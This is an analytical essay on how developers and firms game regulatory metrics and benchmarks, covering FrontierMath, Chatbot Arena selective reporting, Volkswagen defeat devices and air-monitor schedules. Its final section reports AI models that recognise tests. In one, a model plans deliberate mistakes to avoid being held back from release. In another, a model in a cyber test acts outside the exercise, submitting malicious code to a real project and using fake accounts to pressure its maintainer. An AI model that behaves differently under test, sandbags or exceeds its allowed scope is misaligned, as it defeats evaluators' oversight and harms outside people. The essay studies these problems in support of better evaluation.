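The model also treats all developers as one actor. Suppose that in the first example two companies each supply half the data and choose separately. If both stop at 1 unit, each gains 0.5. If one goes to 2, the weight falls to 0.29, and that company gains 0.57 while its rival gains 0.29. The rival then does better by also going to 2, which leaves each company with a gain of 0.4. Competing AI companies would therefore find it hard to hold back without an agreement.

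Agents who coordinate may use their lead to manipulate the algorithm. Zrnic and colleagues cite research on Uber drivers who logged off together, waited for the pricing algorithm to raise fares in response to the shortage, and then logged back on.

### Measuring too early

Companies and individuals often respond to a rule in stages. A loan applicant may need months to build up a credit history that suits a new formula, as Li and Wai (2021) note in *State Dependent Performative Prediction with Stochastic Approximation*. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2022), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, extend the theory to cover this by making each round's data depend on the previous round's data as well as on the rule. In one version, the population moves a fixed share δ of the way in each round:

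dₜ = (1 − δ)dₜ₋₁ + δD(θₜ)

Here dₜ is the data in round *t*, and D(θₜ) is the data the current rule would produce if it stayed in force. When δ is 1, everyone responds at once, as in the original theory.

Suppose ten developers have true scores just below a pass mark of 70, all ten will eventually game the test to reach it, and δ is 0.3. Only about three will have done so after the first round, five after the second and almost all ten after the tenth. A regulator that checks after one round will find less than a third of the eventual gaming, and may conclude that the test is robust.

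European carmakers seem to have been somewhat slow to adapt to the official fuel test. The gap between official and real fuel use was still widening in 2014, seven years after the EU announced its emissions limit, although the test had not changed. The limit was also becoming harder to meet over those years, so slow adaptation explains only part of the widening.

Brown and colleagues found that waiting for the response to a rule to settle before revising it can be slower than revising it every round. They simulated a lender with three groups of borrowers. One group learned of each new rule immediately, one learned a round late and one learned two rounds late. At every strength of response they tried, revising every round reached a stable rule in fewer rounds than waiting for all three groups to catch up. Waiting needed fewer revisions when the response was not too strong, which would matter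 more to a regulator that has to consult an industry each time than to a bank whose software updates the rule automatically.

Their general guarantee for retraining every round also has a stricter condition than the guarantee for populations that respond at once. With squared error, the sensitivity must be below 0.5 instead of below 1.

### How long rules and benchmarks last

Legislators and standards bodies work much more slowly than AI developers, as the dates in this table suggest.

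| Rule or test | Interval | Length |
|---|---|---|
| NEDC car test | From its urban part in 1970 to the first use of its replacement in September 2017 | 47 years |
| WLTP car test | From the start of United Nations work on it in late 2007 to its use for all new EU cars in September 2018 | Almost 11 years |
| EU standards for high-risk AI | From the Commission's request in May 2023 to the date the first high-risk rules apply, December 2027 | About 4½ years |
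| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | From the start of drafting in September 2024 to publication in July 2025 | About 10 months |
| SWE-bench Verified | From publication in August 2024 to OpenAI's decision to stop reporting it in February 2026 | 18 months |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | From launch in July 2025 to saturation in September 2026 | 14 months |

Some of these intervals measure how long a test lasted and others how long it took to write a rule, so they are not strictly comparable. Still, if the Commission revised the Code every two years, a benchmark like Tier 4 could appear and become useless between two revisions. Developers can also respond many times in that period. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra within a few months of each other in 2026, and a company can privately run a public test on its models as often as it likes before each release.

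An AI regulator will therefore usually lead, whether it means to or not. Leading helps the regulator only if it chose its metric with the developers' full response in mind. If developers can inflate their scores by five points, a slow regulator that wants true scores of 70 must set the pass mark at 75 from the start, or it will pass unsafe developers for as long as the rule lasts.

The EU led in this sense with the NEDC, but the urban part of the test was almost forty years old when the EU passed a law that attached fines to the results. The test's designers could hardly have planned for companies with so much to gain from beating it. Carmakers had years to learn how to do so, and most of the improvement they reported over that period was false.

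### The saturation of FrontierMath

A benchmark can also stop being useful because models get better at what it measures. FrontierMath is a set of mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. In July 2025 the best model solved 6.3 per cent of Tier 4, the hardest part of the set, according to Wolf's *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (2025). The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 puts the best score at launch at about 5 per cent. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. By then AI models had solved every problem in the tier at least once, and Epoch declared it saturated (量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026)).

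Some of the rise came from repairs to the test. In June 2026 Epoch released a new version after an audit found errors in 42 per cent of FrontierMath's problems. It corrected 12 Tier 4 problems and removed 7, leaving 43, two of them public, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Models' scores rose across the board, but their ranking stayed much the same, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The scores of 5 and 97.6 per cent therefore come from slightly different tests, but repairs to 19 problems cannot account for most of the difference.

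OpenAI had an unusual opportunity to game FrontierMath because it paid for the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it, including 28 of the original 48 private Tier 4 problems and their solutions. Epoch AI withheld the other 20. If OpenAI had trained its models on the problems it could see, they should do better on those than on the rest. But Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro, an earlier OpenAI model, solved 25 per cent of the Tier 4 problems OpenAI could see and 55 per cent of the withheld ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. On the easier tiers, the model did somewhat better on the problems OpenAI could see, but that difference was not statistically significant either.

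The later scores are more convincing. A score of 97.6 per cent means that GPT-6 Astra solved 40 of the 41 private problems in the new version, so it missed at most one of the withheld ones. Anthropic, which had no such access, reached 88 per cent in June with Claude Fable 5. GPT-6 Astra also contributed to new mathematics that no benchmark contained. Mathematicians had shown that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie at most 240 apart, and OpenAI reports that the model helped reduce that bound to 186.

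FrontierMath therefore mainly shows fast growth in ability. A high score reached quickly is not in itself evidence of gaming, and a regulator that treated it as such would penalise the companies that had improved most. However, such scores do mean that the metric can no longer separate the best models. If a law had imposed extra duties on any model that solved half of Tier 4, it would have covered no models at launch and several of the leading ones a year later.

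Cybersecurity results in the same release are harder to interpret. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because models might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built another test using flaws from the previous three months, and GPT-6 Astra scored 39 per cent. The newer flaws may have been harder to exploit, so we cannot infer from the drop how much the model remembered. But its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored only 5.5 per cent on the new test, which suggests that much of the progress between the two models was real.

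### Whether faster revision would help

Revising metrics more often would help a regulator keep up with improving models. In an earlier example, the stable figure rose by 5 points a round, and retraining ended up 10 points behind it. Revising twice as often would halve that lag, provided developers still had time to respond in each round.

But when developers game the metric, refitting can leave a pass mark stuck at 72 when it should be 75, and revising it faster would only get it stuck there sooner. The regulator would reach a different equilibrium only if it became much faster than the developers, as the email company is with its spam filter. It would then have to trust the developers to lead well, even though companies that foresee the next target may supply misleading evidence. If the two sides moved at about the same speed, neither half of Zrnic and colleagues' result would apply.

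Tests written in a hurry may also be faulty. Epoch needed almost a year to publish a full correction of Tier 4, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro after five months because so many tasks were broken. If a regulator had relied on either test, developers would have had good reason to dispute its decisions.

Some replacement tests are easier to prepare. On 1 September 2026, Epoch introduced a benchmark of 68 unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. GPT-6 Astra solved two within the budget of $300 per problem, and four other models solved none (Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026)). No model could have memorised the answers, because nobody knew them. As solutions appear, Epoch can compare newer models on only problems that were still open when those models' training data ended. It announced this correction in advance, so it will not need to design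 a new test each time.

A regulator can do something similar by committing to a schedule of changes instead of a single number. The EU's car rules set an average target of 93.6 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre for 2025 to 2029 and 49.5 grams for 2030 to 2034, according to the European Commission. Carmakers can plan for the later figure years ahead, and the regulator still leads even though its target moves. But carmakers have to believe the schedule, and the EU has already relaxed how it enforces the first target. An AI regulator could announce when it will replace test questions or raise a pass mark, and leave the slower decision about what to measure to less frequent reviews.

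## Choosing which measurement the regulator sees

A regulator may see only the results that developers choose to report, however often it revises its metric. Suppose a model's true score is 65, the pass mark is 70, and chance shifts each result with a standard deviation of 5 points, so that about two thirds of results fall within 5 points of the true score. The model will pass a single test about 16 per cent of the time. If the developer can test the same model repeatedly and report only the best result, the chance of passing rises to 58 per cent with five runs and 99 per cent with 27.

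### The best of several noisy scores

If the results follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the errors in the *N* tests are independent, the expected best result is:

μ + σ × m(N), where m(N) = ∫ x N φ(x) Φ(x)ᴺ⁻¹ dx

Here φ(x) is the height of the standard bell curve at x, and Φ(x) is the chance that a single result falls below x. The integral weights each value of x by the chance that one of the *N* results lands there and all the others fall below it. The integral is 1.16 for five tests and 2.00 for 27.

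The table applies this to a model with a true score of 1,200 and a σ of 10, roughly the noise in some of the chatbot ratings discussed below.

| Number of tests | Expected best score, independent errors | Expected best score, correlation of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| 5 | 1,211.6 | 1,205.8 |
| 27 | 1,220.0 | 1,210.0 |
| 50 | 1,222.5 | 1,211.2 |

The last column is lower because correlated results tend to be too high or too low together. If a developer tests several variants of a model on the same questions, and the questions happen to suit all of them, every score is too high by a similar amount. The developer can't increase that shared error by choosing among the variants. If any two results have a correlation of ρ, the gain from choosing shrinks to σ√(1 − ρ) × m(N), so a correlation of 0.75 halves it.

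Variants may also differ in quality, in which case some of the gain is real. If true scores and noise each have a standard deviation of 10, the top-scoring of 27 variants will score about 28 points above the average. Roughly half of that lead would remain on a fresh test.

Running many tests would help the regulator if it saw all the results. The average of 27 independent results for one model has a standard deviation of only 1.9 points, so the regulator would know the true score much more precisely than it could from one result.

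### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, a website launched in 2023, lets anyone type a request, read answers from two anonymous AI models and vote for the better one. It turns the votes into ratings, as chess federations do with game results. By 2025 it was the best-known ranking of chatbots, and developers advertised their positions on it.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied records of about two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, an AI company that suspected the site of showing its models too rarely. The team learned that some developers were testing several unreleased variants under false names and could keep the results private. In a sample of contests from January to March 2025, they found 27 such variants from Meta, 10 from Google and none from academic laboratories.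 Meta had another 16 on the site's ranking for models that interpret images.

If random error in test scores has a standard deviation of 10 points, a developer that tests 27 equally good variants can expect its best score to be 20 points too high. If it reports only that score, its model would tend to score higher than a rival that was 15 points better but took the test only once.

Singh and colleagues simulated much larger gains, but their paper gives inconsistent figures: about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. By the formula above, those gains would require standard deviations of about 65 and 27 points. LMArena, which ran the site, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the researchers had chosen the spread arbitrarily. Its own simulation put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. That implies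 a standard deviation of about 5 points, at which 27 tests would add about 10 points.

The researchers also ran a small experiment on LMArena. They submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied that the margins of error overlapped, so the difference was ordinary statistical noise. That is correct, but a developer can exploit such noise by publishing only the higher score. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097, a gap that noise alone would not easily explain.

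LMArena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, distinguishes between choosing a model variant that scored well by luck and choosing one that is better, and argues that helping developers find their best model is one purpose of a benchmark. It adds that the bias from luck fades as the site collects more votes. If a model's published rating combines 3,000 votes from before its release with 3,000 new ones, about half of that bias remains. The distinction is sound, but "better" here means more popular with the site's voters, and a developer can select for popularity without making its model more accurate or safer.

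Private testing also gave developers data. When Singh and colleagues tested three variants instead of one, their share of the site's requests rose from 5.9 to 19.4 per cent. They then trained models on data from the site, and raising its share of the training mixture from zero to 70 per cent increased a model's win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. LMArena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses an AI judge, so the result shows little about human voters. It is stronger evidence that developers can prepare for this style of test than of how many points they gained on the site.

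### Llama 4 and the new rules

When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, its announcement, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, credited an "experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick with a rating of 1,417 on the ranking site LMArena. That rating put it second on the site, but people could only download a different version. When LMArena tested the public version, it came 32nd, according to Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

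LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's contests. The Decoder (2025) reported that the model gave long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons. LMArena said Meta should have been clearer that it had customized the model to please human voters. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder.

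Choosing the best of 27 noisy scores cannot explain a fall from second place to 32nd. Meta had submitted a different product from the one it released, much as carmakers sent modified cars to the laboratory. Retesting the experimental version would not have exposed the difference, because voters did prefer it, so LMArena had to test the released version.

LMArena, now called Arena, has since changed its rules. It had planned to mark a score as provisional only if the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. Under the broader rule it adopted in September 2025, recorded in its *Leaderboard Changelog*, any model that the site tested anonymously before release carries a "preliminary" tag until it has collected enough new votes.

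The current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, also requires developers that want to publish a score shortly before release to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one they will release. Arena removes the model from the ranking if the two differ. Once Arena starts testing a public model, the developer cannot stop the test or suppress the score.

Arena did not adopt the two reforms proposed by Singh and colleagues that would have restricted selection most directly: permanently publishing every private result and limiting each developer to a fixed number of variants at a time, such as three. Developers may still test as many variants as Arena has room for, see the results in private and withdraw a variant early. The NeurIPS version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* still reports that one developer tested 27 variants and describes the practice as undisclosed,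 although LMArena maintains that it has published its policy since March 2024.

### The software around an AI agent

Developers have even more settings to choose from when they test AI agents, which carry out long tasks by using other software. An agent consists of a model and a harness, the program that gives the model its instructions and tools and controls what it can remember and when it tries again. The developer also sets how much computation the model may use for reasoning, often called its effort level, and how many attempts it gets.

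In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran three models with three harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The minimal harness could not recover from errors. The improved one managed the model's memory better and retried failed operations. The full one also checked the model's work and could return to an earlier state. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over two runs.

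| Model | Minimal harness | Improved harness | Full harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |

Changing the harness moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model moved it by only 2.5 to 5. Each model also came first with one of the three harnesses, though Kimi's lead over GPT-5.4 with the improved harness was only one task in 200. Zhang and colleagues had chosen models of similar ability and harnesses of very different quality, which made the harness likely to look more important. Still, all three models improved with each better harness, which would be unlikely by chance alone.

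Epoch AI found that changing the harness alone could change scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. Scores can also vary with the computing resources allocated to the test. In Anthropic's *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals*, the most and least generous allocations produced scores 6 points apart on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work.

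The number of attempts can matter even more. A model with an even chance of completing each task in a test will score about 50 per cent with one attempt per task, but about 97 per cent with five independent attempts if any success counts. The gain is usually smaller in practice because attempts are correlated. A model that misunderstands a task once will probably do so again. Even so, a score is hard to interpret if the developer does not say how many attempts it allowed.

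In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all released models within about a week and published tables comparing them with their rivals. *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) found that the companies assembled these tables from their own tests, public rankings and one another's announcements. They only partly disclosed how they ran the tests. On the AutomationBench test, Anthropic reported a score of 26.9 per cent for its Claude Opus 5, while Meta reported 50.3 per cent for the same model. On OSWorld 2.0, Anthropic reported 75.4 per cent for Opus 5 and Meta reported 68.3 per cent.

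Meta's AutomationBench figure for Anthropic's model was much more favorable than Anthropic's own, so these differences don't show that Meta was trying to make its rival look bad. The two companies may have used different test versions, tools or limits. Without a full account of the settings, neither a reader nor a regulator could tell which figure better reflects the model's ability.

Benchmark operators have begun to disclose more. Arena now labels many models with their effort level, and some entries on its coding ranking also name the harness. Terminal-Bench version 4.0 sets the time, memory and processing power for each task at levels meant to keep shortages from affecting the score. Epoch AI lists Terminal-Bench results by model and harness, but notes that some harnesses adjust the effort level in ways that an outside evaluator cannot see or change.

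For a test of dangerous abilities, a developer may prefer a low score. If σ were 10, the worst of 27 results would be about 20 points too low, just as the best would be about 20 points too high. A developer could also test with a minimal harness, a low effort level and a single attempt, and truthfully report that its model stayed below the threshold. Customers with better software might then get much stronger performance from the same model.

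### Banks that measure their own risk

Banking provides the closest precedent for a regulator that relies on a firm's own model. Banks must fund part of their lending with capital, meaning shareholders' money that can absorb losses. Under Basel II, a set of international rules that Germany introduced in 2007, a bank could calculate how much capital it needed from its own estimates of how likely its borrowers were to default, and lower estimates reduced the amount it had to hold.

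Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022), in *The limits of model-based regulation*, used records of individual German loans to examine the results of the new approach. Because it was introduced in stages, they could compare lending under the old and new rules while both were in force. This helps to separate the effect of the rules from that of the financial crisis, which affected borrowers under both sets of rules.

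In an earlier version of the paper, Behn and colleagues reported that banks' estimates were 0.5 to 1 percentage point below the actual default rates, or 50 to 100 more defaults per 10,000 loans than the banks had told the regulator to expect. The published paper also found that banks underreported risk more when they had more to gain from it. An unexpectedly deep recession could make honest forecasts too low, but it would not explain this pattern. Large banks benefited from the new rules at the expense of smaller ones.

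In *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, Plosser and Santos (2014) removed differences between borrowers by comparing different banks' risk estimates for the same loan. They used American syndicated loans, in which several banks lend jointly to one company and each estimates the risk separately. Banks with less capital, which had the most to gain from a low estimate, tended to report lower risk. Across a bank's whole loan portfolio, the difference in the estimated chance of default could be as large as one percentage point.

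Plosser and Santos still found a link between low capital and low estimates after controlling for each bank's permanent characteristics, which would include any lasting differences in optimism or method. The link was stronger for loans that were large, risky or hard for outsiders to judge.

In the published version of their study, *Banks' incentives and inconsistent risk models*, Plosser and Santos found that the estimates of banks with little capital explained loan interest rates less well than other banks' estimates did, so they seem to have contained less information. If banks with little capital had learned something reassuring about their borrowers, their estimates should have explained the rates at least as well.

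Banks can disagree about the risk of the same loan without gaming the rules. Firestone and Rezende (2013), in *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?*, compared nine large American banks' risk estimates for loans they had in common. The estimates varied widely, but only a few banks were consistently high or low, so much of the variation may come from honest differences in method. The evidence of gaming is that the banks erred in the direction their incentives favored.

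These studies do not show how the banks arrived at low estimates. A bank might have tried several defensible models and kept the one that required the least capital, much like reporting the best of 27 scores. It might also have adjusted the estimates directly. The regulator gets a biased figure either way, but requiring firms to report every test would help only if the bank had chosen among models.

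The design of the syndicated-loan study would also work for AI. If a developer, a customer and an independent laboratory all tested the same model, a regulator could check whether their results differed in ways that favored each party's interests. AI regulators need such comparisons more than bank regulators do, because they have no equivalent of loan defaults to count a few years later.

### Which reporting rules would help

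The most useful rule would probably require a fresh test of the finished model. Suppose a developer privately tests 27 equally good variants, picks the highest scorer and then has to register it for one official test whose result will count. The variant's expected score in that test is its true score, so the developer gains no expected advantage from picking the highest scorer. The regulator doesn't need to know how many private tests there were. Arena applies a weaker form of this rule by warning readers with a preliminary tag until enough new votes have arrived.

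The registration should identify the exact version of the model, the harness, the effort level, the number of attempts and the scoring method. It should also commit the developer to reporting every result, or the developer could register several official tests and mention only the best. The developer must then release the model it registered. Otherwise it could test one model and release another, as Meta did with Llama 4. The evidence for registration comes mainly from the arithmetic, because none of these studies observed AI developers under such a rule.

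Requiring developers to report every run would reveal more but be much harder to enforce. A company can run a public benchmark on its own computers without telling anyone, and it constantly tests unfinished models. A narrower duty to report all runs of the finished model would be more practical. Regulators could then use the average score or adjust for the number of runs.

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) argues that scores are comparable only if evaluators fix and disclose the harness and the versions of all the software involved. But Zhang and colleagues point out that any standard harness will suit some models better than others. Scores from a standard harness may also understate what a model can do with software built for it. For a safety test, a regulator should therefore require two results, one with a common harness and one with the developer's strongest configuration.

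None of the main AI laws clearly requires developers to register tests in advance, report every run or use a common test configuration. The EU AI Act comes closest. It requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them with standardised, state-of-the-art methods and document how they did so, but it does not prescribe a single harness or set of tests. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act largely leave the choice of tests to developers, and any stricter conditions in the American federal framework are still secret. The EU's AI Office can demand documents, and it could use that power to ask a developer how many times it ran a test, and with what settings, before it chose the result it submitted.

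## Behaving differently when tested

Registering a model before an official test does not help if the model behaves differently in tests than it does elsewhere. A product that can recognise test conditions can meet the metric during tests without meeting it in ordinary use.

### A product with two states

Suppose that a product is always either in a test or in ordinary use. The regulator requires an improvement of *s* units but can measure it only in the test. Providing the improvement in ordinary use costs the developer *s*²/2. Providing it only in the test costs almost nothing, because tests take up so little of the product's life. But the developer must then build and hide a switch that recognises the test, at a cost of *F*. It also faces a penalty *K* if the regulator discovers the switch, which happens with probability *p*. The developer's payoff from using the switch instead of complying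 honestly is:

*s*²/2 − *F* − *pK*

Only the first term depends on how strict the rule is. The table assumes that the switch costs 2 to build, the regulator has a one in ten chance of discovering it, and the penalty is 60, so the expected cost of using it is 8.

| Required improvement | Cost of honest compliance | Payoff from the switch | Improvement in the test | Improvement in ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
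| 2 | 2 | −6 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4.5 | −3.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 8 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 12.5 | 4.5 | 5 | 0 |
| 6 | 18 | 10 | 6 | 0 |

A stricter rule helps until the requirement reaches 4, where the developer does equally well either way and we assume it stays honest. Beyond that point, the improvement in ordinary use disappears while test results keep getting better, because a switch that changes behavior during tests costs the same however many points it has to supply. In the earlier example, where the developer mixed improvement with gaming, each extra point of gaming cost more than the last, so a tougher target still produced some real progress.

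To keep the developer honest at a requirement of 6, the regulator would have to raise the expected penalty from 6 to 16. It could do so by raising either the penalty to 160 or the chance of discovery to about 27 per cent.

### Truck engines in 1998

In October 1998 the American government settled with seven makers of heavy diesel engines, including Caterpillar, Cummins and Volvo, which together had 95 per cent of the US market. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *DOJ, EPA Announce One Billion Dollar Settlement with Diesel Engine Industry* (1998), the companies' engines met the limit on nitrogen oxides (NOx), which contribute to smog, in the official 20-minute laboratory test, but emitted up to three times the limit on the highway. The government said the companies had installed "defeat devices", the legal term for equipment that weakens a vehicle's emission controls outside the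 test.

The engine's computer sensed timing, speed and temperature, and emissions stayed low only in conditions similar to the test, an Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) official said at the time, as quoted in Transport Topics' *Volkswagen Scandal Harkens Back to Truck Engine Makers’ 1998 Battle With EPA* (2015). The companies had sold about 1.3 million of these engines. The government estimated that the engines produced more than 1.3 million tons of excess NOx in 1998 alone, or 6 per cent of all NOx from cars, trucks and industry.

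The settlement cost the companies more than $1 billion, but most of that paid for cleaner engines, repairs and new testing. The civil penalty was $83.4 million, about $64 per engine. The companies did not admit breaking the law. They complained that the EPA had known about their designs, according to Transport Topics' *Diesel Engine Makers Say EPA Knew About Designs and Test*.

General Motors had already paid $45 million in 1995 over half a million Cadillacs that emitted more carbon monoxide when the climate control was on, and Honda and Ford had settled defeat-device charges four months before the engine makers did. The government therefore required the engine makers to pass extra tests designed to reveal any new defeat devices.

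### Volkswagen

In 2006 Volkswagen's engineers began designing a diesel engine for the American market, where a stricter NOx standard was about to take effect. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, they realised that they could not meet the standard with a car that enough Americans would buy, so they decided to cheat. The two-state model predicts this response when honest compliance becomes too expensive, although a single case can't show how often companies respond this way.

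The official driving cycle for emissions tests was public, and Volkswagen's engineers wrote software to recognise it. When the software detected the cycle, the car kept its emissions within the limit. On the road, the software reduced the emission controls, and NOx rose to as much as 40 times the American standard. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 of these cars in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016.

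The engineers also improved the switch over time. When parts began to fail in about 2012, the engineers suspected that the cars were spending too long in low-emission mode, which put extra stress on the exhaust system. In 2014 they changed the software so that cars started in road mode and switched to low-emission mode only when they detected a test. They also made detection more reliable by checking the steering wheel's angle. Volkswagen installed the new version in cars that customers already owned, and told regulators and customers that the update would make the cars more durable and reduce emissions.

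A small university study revealed a problem that both the manufacturer's routine tests of cars in use and the EPA's own sample of a few dozen vehicles a year had missed. Thompson, Carder and colleagues fitted three diesel cars with portable measuring equipment and drove them on five routes in California that covered cities, highways and mountains (*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, 2014). One car emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted NOx and another 5 to 20 times. Both were Volkswagens, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015).

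The same two cars passed the official test in a California government laboratory, with NOx at about half the limit or less. Cold engines could not explain their higher emissions on the road, because the researchers took those measurements with the engines already warm. The third car stayed at or below the limit on every type of route except the mountain one, where it emitted about ten times the limit. It used the same kind of exhaust treatment as one of the Volkswagens, so the technology could evidently do much better on the road. Thompson and colleagues warned against generalizing from three cars, but the results gave regulators enough reason to investigate.

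For more than 18 months, Volkswagen employees blamed innocent technical faults. In September 2015, after the regulators demanded an explanation, the company admitted that the cars contained defeat devices, according to *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* by CARB, California's air regulator. Volkswagen later pleaded guilty to three felonies: conspiracy, obstruction of justice and importing the cars with false statements. Prosecutors also charged six executives and employees.

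The criminal and civil penalties of $4.3 billion came to about $7,300 per car, more than a hundred times the 1998 penalty of $64 per engine. Earlier settlements of $15.7 billion brought the total to about $34,000 per car. But when the engineers made their choice in 2006, the 1998 penalty was the best-known one for a whole industry.

So the mechanism returned within a decade of the largest enforcement action in the history of the Clean Air Act, at a different company and in a different class of vehicle that the extra tests agreed in 1998 did not cover. The earlier case still helped to expose the later one. West Virginia University (2002) developed a mobile system for measuring truck emissions as part of the work that followed the 1998 settlements, and the same research centre later tested the Volkswagens.

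### Air monitors on a public schedule

A similar gap can appear without any software if people know when the regulator will be measuring. American counties must keep fine particles in the air below a national limit. Counties that fail face stricter rules for their factories and can lose federal money for roads. Monitoring every day costs about twice as much as monitoring one day in six, so the EPA has let many sites monitor every sixth day, on a schedule it published a year ahead.

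*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite readings to compare air pollution on monitored and unmonitored days at 1,193 sites from 2001 to 2013. The ground monitors ran one day in six, but the satellite passed over every morning. Weather doesn't follow a six-day cycle, and traffic and factory work mostly follow the seven-day week, so almost nothing except the monitoring schedule could produce a regular difference between monitored and unmonitored days.

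Particle levels were 1.6 per cent higher on unmonitored days, a gap about as large as the usual difference between weekdays and weekends. They were flat for five days and dropped on the sixth, when monitoring took place. Zou found no such pattern at sites that monitored every day, or around monitors that followed the same schedule but measured pollutants with no legal limit. When a site closed, the gap disappeared because pollution rose on what would have been its monitoring days. The schedule had therefore produced brief reductions on monitoring days, with little sign that polluters made up for them on other days.

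The response was much stronger than average in places that were close to failing. The gap was more than 7 per cent after a month in which a county's particle level had exceeded the annual limit, but there was no gap when the air had been clean. As in the two-state model, behaviour differed most between the two states when an honest result would have been most damaging.

Local governments probably contributed to this, since individual factories rarely know last month's readings or have a reason to protect the county's average. Zou found that these governments were 10 per cent more likely to begin a public air-quality warning on a monitored day. The warnings ask people to drive less and save energy. The increase accounts for only about 100 of the 6,232 warnings in the data, so it can explain only part of the gap.

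The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) supports the general concern but differs from Zou on the details. It used a different set of pollution estimates, for 2014 to 2020. At sites that measured one day in three, where Zou had found no significant difference, pollution was about 9 per cent higher on unmonitored days. The result for sites that measured one day in six was inconclusive. Pollution was also about 4 per cent higher when monitors that normally ran every day were off. Nobody can anticipate an unscheduled day off, so some of these differences must have a cause other than anticipation, possibly that local agencies switch monitors off when they expect bad air.

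The evaluation found no proof of malicious behaviour at any particular site. But among the sites with worse air on unmonitored days, 18 per cent would have gone from passing to failing if the unmeasured pollution had counted. The EPA has since agreed to restrict who receives the schedule.

### AI models that notice tests

*Evaluation awareness* is an AI model's ability to tell that it is being tested. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could escape notice before release. In one experiment cited by Ferrara (2026) in *Defeat Devices in AI Systems*, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 on a standard measure of this ability. Given one record from a test and one from real use, it would therefore rate the test as more test-like 83 per cent of the time,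 compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Newer models may do better.

A model's awareness of a test makes the result wrong only if it changes the model's behaviour. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) reproduces an early example from Anthropic's Claude 3.7. The model was taking a biology test, and the accompanying documents said that a high score would prevent its release. In its written reasoning, the model first planned some deliberate mistakes. It then suggested that the real purpose was probably to see whether it would cheat, and it went on to give correct answers. An evaluator who saw only those answers would have recorded an honest result, though the model's stated reason for honesty was that it was being tested.

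Kovařík and colleagues use a simple calculation to show how much this could matter. In their example, a company thinks there is an even chance that its coding assistant is misaligned, meaning that it would sometimes write insecure code on purpose. The company will release the assistant only if it passes all 1,000 tests, the strictest possible pass mark. If a misaligned assistant misbehaved in 1 per cent of cases, whether or not it was being tested, it would almost certainly fail at least one test. A perfect record would therefore reduce the odds of misalignment to less than 1 in 20,000.

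If a misaligned assistant could recognise every test and behave well in it, a perfect record would not change the odds that the assistant was misaligned. If it instead recognised nine tests in ten and misbehaved in 1 per cent of the others, a perfect record would lower the chance of misalignment only from 50 to 27 per cent. The company could make up for this partial recognition by running ten times as many tests, but no number of tests would help if the assistant recognised them all.

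An incident in July 2026 shows that evaluation awareness can also have the opposite effect. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on a simulated network, with a connection to the internet (AISI, 2026). In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. AISI says no harm resulted.

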